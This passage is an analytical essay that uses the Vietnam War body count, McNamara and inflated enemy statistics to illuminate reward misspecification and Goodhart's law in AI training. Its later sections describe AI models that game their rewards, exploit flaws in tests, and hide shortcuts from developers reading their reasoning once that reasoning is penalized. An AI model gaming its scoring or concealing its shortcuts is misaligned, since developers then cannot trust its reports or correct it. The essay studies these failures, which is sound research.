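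The pressure for low numbers also affected the figures for regular troops. MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South at the end of January 1968, when communist forces began the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on cities and bases across South Vietnam. By July it had raised its figure for that January by 68 percent, to 93,501. An error that large could make the attrition calculation badly wrong even if the body count was accurate.

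Westmoreland had concluded in the spring of 1967 that his forces had reached the crossover point. The CIA reported on 23 May that the communists were still expanding their main forces and could probably sustain their strength for another year. McNamara later judged that the CIA had been right.

### Was McNamara deceived?

McNamara had doubts well before that dispute. According to Daddis, Johnson asked him at a White House meeting in December 1965 whether victory was uncertain no matter what they did militarily. "That's right," McNamara replied. "We have been too optimistic."

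McNamara set out his doubts at length after another trip to Vietnam, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, dated 14 October 1966. He called the large number of enemy killed the "one thing demonstrably going for us" over the past year. Allowing for possible exaggeration, he believed the enemy was losing more than 60,000 men a year. Yet he saw no sign that its morale was about to break, and thought it could more than replace its losses.

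Much of the memorandum was about things that are hard to count. McNamara reported that most rural people expected the Viet Cong to stay and the government to leave, and that government officials were often apathetic or corrupt. He wrote that pacification had "if anything gone backward", and he considered the large battles mostly irrelevant to pacification as long as the United States didn't lose them. He doubted that even many more troops could kill enough of the enemy to break its morale while it believed it could outlast the Americans, so he recommended leveling off American forces at 470,000.

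This does not read like the work of someone whom the body count had fooled, or who thought that anything unmeasured didn't exist. But McNamara had been less open to bad news in 1963. That October the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics he favored to argue that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked Secretary of State Rusk to make sure it never happened again, though by December he was admitting that the bureau's conclusion was right. This failure differed from the McNamara fallacy because the evidence he resisted was numerical.

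McNamara defended the count in his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, written with VanDemark. He conceded that nobody can quantify honor or beauty, but held that "things you can count, you ought to count", including deaths in a war of attrition. He also admitted that the reports were often misleading. When *Newsweek* asked him that year whether he had relied too heavily on the body count, he said no and blamed the strategy, in an exchange that Watson quotes in *Looking Back on the Vietnam War*. He was right that an attrition strategy requires some estimate of enemy losses. But he had helped give Westmoreland the attrition goal at Honolulu, so blaming the strategy doesn't clear him of responsibility.

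The best-known stories about McNamara and numbers come from other people. One is Lansdale's "x-factor". Phillips tells another in *'Tangibles' vs. 'Intangibles' in Vietnam*, an excerpt from the same memoir. Lansdale once laid handmade pistols, old French rifles and bamboo stakes on McNamara's desk to show that poorly equipped guerrillas were winning because of their ideas. McNamara listened for about ten minutes and asked if that was all. Phillips concludes that McNamara could think only in tangibles.

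Phillips knew Vietnam well. He served there with the Army, the CIA and the US aid agency between 1954 and 1968, according to HistoryNet's *A political insider gives his view on what went wrong*. But he published the stories more than 40 years after the events, and he shared Lansdale's belief that officials had ignored a better way to fight. The journalist David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) did much to spread the view that McNamara was trapped by his own statistics. Halberstam relied heavily on interviews, and readers often can't tell who supplied a detail.

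The memorandum is better evidence of what McNamara believed in October 1966, because he wrote it for the president at the time. It can't disprove stories about 1962, because he may have changed his mind in between. It also makes his later decisions harder to excuse. He told Johnson that killing more of the enemy would probably not end the war soon, but in the same document he recommended up to 70,000 more troops for 1967.

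### What would an accurate count have missed?

The Systems Analysis office roughly estimated that communist combat units lost about 44,900 men in 1966, including prisoners, defectors and deserters as well as the dead. Yet the units ended the year with 20,600 more men than they started with, so they must have taken in about 65,500 replacements. The office thought 55,300 of these had come from the North. Even an accurate count of the dead could not alone have shown whether the communist forces were growing or shrinking.

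The enemy could also limit its losses by avoiding battle. During Attleboro, Daddis writes, the Viet Cong refused to fight after the first week of November. They withdrew toward Cambodia and came back once the Americans had left. Major General William DePuy, who had taken charge of the operation, was very pleased with the 1,016 enemy casualties his units reported. He later said he had been surprised by how hard the Viet Cong were to find, and that they "controlled the battle better".

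The same thing seems to have happened across the country. Thayer reprints a Systems Analysis comparison of the last quarters of 1965 and 1966. Armed helicopter sorties doubled from about 14,000 to 28,600 a month, and ground operations increased too, but the enemy's rate of loss did not change significantly. Sending more troops after an army that can avoid fights it doesn't want may not kill many more of its soldiers. Such an army can also keep its losses below the crossover point for as long as it is willing to wait.

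This evidence has a weakness, because the loss estimates relied on the body count, with allowances for the wounded, prisoners and deserters. In early 1967 the analysts revised those allowances, and estimated enemy losses for 1966 fell from 2,260 a week to about 1,730 with no change in the body count. Losses could also have risen despite the flat trend if units padded their reports less in 1966 than in 1965, but there is no obvious reason to think they did.

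Heavy losses could still hurt the communists. *The War in Numbers* concludes that their 1968 offensives seriously weakened their forces, and the government gained a great deal of ground in the countryside over the next year and a half. But the communists had chosen to launch those offensives, so a fall in the body count could mean either that they were running out of men or that they were saving them for an attack. Better inspection could have corrected an inflated count, but an officer in Saigon still could not have told from the corrected figure which was happening.

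## How well does the case fit reward misspecification in AI?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The score, called the reward, is usually a proxy for what the designers want. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward does not fully capture that goal. For example, a developer who wants working software might reward a model for passing a set of tests, but code can pass the tests and still not do what users need.

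*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes specification gaming as pursuing the letter of the instructions but not the intent. The coding model would be gaming its tests if it wrote a program that recognized them and printed the expected answers. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) points to many publicized cases since late 2024 of powerful reasoning models exploiting their specifications, and warns that gaming limits developers' ability to teach skills they can't easily verify. Some models game their specifications much less than others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

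A misspecified reward can do harm even if nobody games it, as an honest body count could have done in Vietnam. A helicopter crew that shot farmers and reported them as Viet Cong was gaming the count.

### Who in AI cites the case?

Writers on AI seem to cite the McNamara fallacy more often than the body count, and they mostly use it to criticize how people evaluate AI systems. The workbook *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) uses it to warn against relying too much on quantitative methods. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) lists the fallacy's four steps and applies them to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Many benchmarks contain only multiple-choice questions because those are easy to score. This can produce "phantom progress", where scores rise but real-world performance doesn't. For instance, a model with excellent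 prediction scores might propose materials that are impossible in practice. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a 2020 article on recommender systems by Jannach and Bauer that has the fallacy in its title.

Texts on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rarely seem to mention body counts and usually illustrate reward misspecification with other examples. The field's stock example also comes from Vietnam, but from the colonial period. The government of French colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses this example along with school tests, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes it in more detail.

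The body count is a better example than the rat bounty of a score that depends on self-reporting. A rat catcher had to hand over a tail, but a battalion could report a body that nobody else would ever see. The rat bounty is easier to explain, though, and historians don't have to argue about what French officials believed.

One machine-learning paper, *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023), does work directly with wartime measurements. It investigates whether data available during the war could have improved the Hamlet Evaluation System, the computerized security ratings that helped planners choose where to bomb. It treats the ratings as a decision rule to improve and contains little about what happens when people's careers depend on a number.

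### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together. They imagine a "regulator" who wants to advance a goal but can act only on a measure of it. They do not discuss Vietnam, but the war includes at least a rough example of each.

| Variant | What breaks the link between measure and goal | Example from Vietnam |
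|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raised them | A rifle company and a helicopter crew both report the same dead |
| Extremal | Extreme scores arise in conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds | The 9th Infantry Division reports a kill ratio of 76 to 1 |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the relationship | MACV removes militias and political workers from its total of enemy strength |
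| Adversarial | Somebody with different goals acts on the measure | Commanders file false reports to avoid losing their commands |

Regressional failure can occur without dishonesty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. A coach who knows how weakly height correlates with skill can discount height accordingly. A general could not easily do the same with body counts, because errors tended to inflate them by an unknown amount. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest version of regressional failure, by contrast, errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it.

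The kill ratio is an imperfect example of the extremal variant. A rise from 8:1 to 12:1 might well mean that a division was fighting better. At 76:1, with so few captured weapons, a more likely explanation is that many of the dead were not soldiers. But nobody had shown that the ratio tracked success even at ordinary levels. The division's way of fighting also helped produce the extreme figure, so the case could fit the adversarial variant too.

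The causal example is the weakest. It concerns enemy strength rather than the body count, and whether it is causal depends on who counts as the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about a teacher who alters grades. The failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial if someone else is using the grades to judge the teacher. MACV used the strength figure to judge its own campaign, but it also sent the figure to a president who was judging MACV, so the example could be classified either way.

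The adversarial variant fits best, especially the kind that Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In a cobra effect, the regulator offers an incentive tied to a measure, and the agent finds another way to raise the measure. The Army created such an incentive when it judged battalions by their body counts. Campbell used the body count as an example, but the model that Manheim and Garrabrant label "Campbell's law" fits less well because it has no such incentive. In that model, agents with goals of their own exploit a measure that the regulator is going to use anyway.

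The communist forces were adversaries too. When they slipped away from a battle, they lowered the body count without becoming any weaker. But they did so to save their men, and the effect on American statistics was incidental.

AI researchers have applied the same four variants to reward models, which developers train to predict human judgments and then use to score another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model could then learn to favor length, and selecting for its scores would produce longer answers that are no better. The paper left adversarial effects aside because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the score deliberately. The gaming that Nishimura-Gasparian describes makes it much less safe to assume the same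 of current models.

### Why the highest scores can be the worst guide

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when somebody selects only the highest scores. They start with a simple equation:

measure = goal + error

An invented example shows how selection can go wrong. Ten battalions each kill 100 enemy soldiers in a quarter but pad their reports by different amounts.

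| Number of battalions | Enemy actually killed by each | Padding | Reported by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 250 |

If the division promotes the two commanders with the highest counts, it promotes the two who padded most. If it also relieves the two with the lowest counts, who were the only honest ones, and replaces them with officers who copy the top two's methods, the average reported count rises from 126 to 145, while the battalions still kill 100 each. Selection alone produces this rise, without any commander changing his own behavior.

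The size of the largest errors matters a lot. Suppose one of the honest battalions had really killed 130. It would rank third, behind the battalions that reported 140 and 250. If no battalion could pad its count by more than 20, the honest battalion would rank first.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang make this precise by comparing different distributions of error. When errors are normally distributed (a bell curve), very large ones are extremely rare, so a very high score usually reflects a good result as well as a lucky error. If the goal is also normally distributed and its correlation with the measure is 0.9, the expected true result is 81 percent of the score, with both measured from their averages. This percentage is the same however high the score is. Among the top scorers, the correlation between goal and measure falls toward zero as the cutoff rises, but very slowly.

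A heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, produces very large errors much more often. A moderately high score may still be a good sign, but if huge errors are more common than exceptional results, an enormous score is most likely due to a huge error and carries almost no information about the goal. The expected true result rises with the score at first, then falls back toward the average. Among the top scorers, a higher score can therefore predict a worse result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, selecting more strongly for high scores stops helping but does no damage.

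Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is strict. Even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which is high for social science, selecting more tightly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

Nobody knows whether the padding of body counts in Vietnam followed a heavy-tailed distribution. It plausibly did, because a battalion could not kill more guerrillas than there were in its district but could report any number its superiors would believe.

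The basic model also assumes that the error is independent of the goal. That might be roughly true of a clerk adding bodies to a report. It is false for a unit that shells a village and reports the dead villagers as enemy, because the same action raises the error and damages the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the case they call benign, goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, and selecting for the measure still improves the goal. In another example, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the expected goal to its minimum. With one choice of parameters, doubling the cutoff score cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. The second example looks more like the Mekong Delta, though only in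 its general shape.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) recommends using several measures that constrain one another and regularly reviewing whether each still tracks what it is supposed to track. In Vietnam, captured weapons could have served as a check on body counts, because they were harder to invent than bodies. But MACV already had both figures, and more than 180 metrics in all. Additional measures are of little use unless someone compares them and is willing to act on discrepancies.

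### Officers and trained models

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says that people, like AI agents, tend to maximize a proxy instead of the value behind it once the proxy becomes their core objective. The body count partly supports this comparison, but officers and trained models come to maximize a proxy in different ways.

An officer who padded a report knew what the count was for, and knew that a false number would not help win the war. He also had legal and moral duties that did not depend on his score, and some soldiers acted on theirs. The anonymous sergeant wrote to Westmoreland, and Major Taylor questioned his superior about the people in the rice paddy. "Specification gaming" may describe the incentive behind killings that raised the count, but it doesn't make anyone less responsible for them.

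AI models can also know the intent, since current ones can often explain a rule correctly. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can lead a model to treat rules it appears to understand as obstacles if breaking them earns more reward on average than obeying them, even after penalties for detected violations. A battalion commander in the Delta faced similar incentives, since a high count was likely to be rewarded and unlikely to be checked.

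Gasser and colleagues think the main difference is that in AI "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". They compare AI with Volkswagen, where engineers had to understand the emissions test, think of a way around it and write software that detected the test and changed how the car ran. An officer who wanted a higher body count also had to think of a method and carry it out, and he could refuse at any point. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to think of a method, because an attempt that happens to exploit a flaw in the scoring earns a high reward, and training then makes similar attempts more common.

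This difference is real, but Gasser and colleagues overstate it. They write that people "often stubbornly disregard even obvious optimizations" and that an AI model won't. But training can only reinforce a shortcut that a model has tried, and developers can penalize shortcuts they detect. Gasser and colleagues also describe models as adapting during evaluation. That is true when the evaluation supplies the training reward, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed during a separate test. Developers may use the results to build the next version, in which case people again come between the test results and changes to the model.

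The McNamara fallacy corresponds to a different problem in AI, a reward that omits part of the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a goal with many attributes and a reward that covers only some of them. It derives conditions under which leaving out any attribute makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. This can happen, for example, when an optimizer with limited resources takes them away from whatever the reward omits. Likewise, helicopters that a division sends to look for bodies can't protect villages at the same time.

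McNamara tracked the body count, but he could also read reports on village politics, as he did by 1966. Training has no second source like this, so whatever the reward leaves out cannot directly affect which behavior training reinforces. The last step of the McNamara fallacy, that what isn't measured doesn't exist, therefore describes training almost literally. The developers are in McNamara's position, since they can look at other evidence and change the reward, or carry on.

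### Penalizing candor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of gaming. This reasoning is probably their closest equivalent to a frank report from a battalion commander. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

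Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of words related to gaming fell by 61 percent, while features of the solutions that suggested gaming became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

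If the 26 percent rise applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken silently rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was going away. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

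An army could get a similar result by punishing officers who admit that their counts are unreliable. The reports would contain fewer doubts, but the counts would be no better. Google did not test this analogy, but MACV came close to such a policy in 1967, when it refused to accept higher estimates of enemy strength. The evidence from Google is cleaner in one respect, because historians cannot compare MACV with a similar command that welcomed bad news.

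An officer who keeps a doubt out of his report still has it, so Kinnard could later uncover such doubts in an anonymous survey of the generals. Developers have no equally simple way to recover what training has removed from a model's reasoning.

Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, but leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it honest. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models with a different penalty, for drifting far from their starting point. The models still learned to exploit the scoring, while their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.
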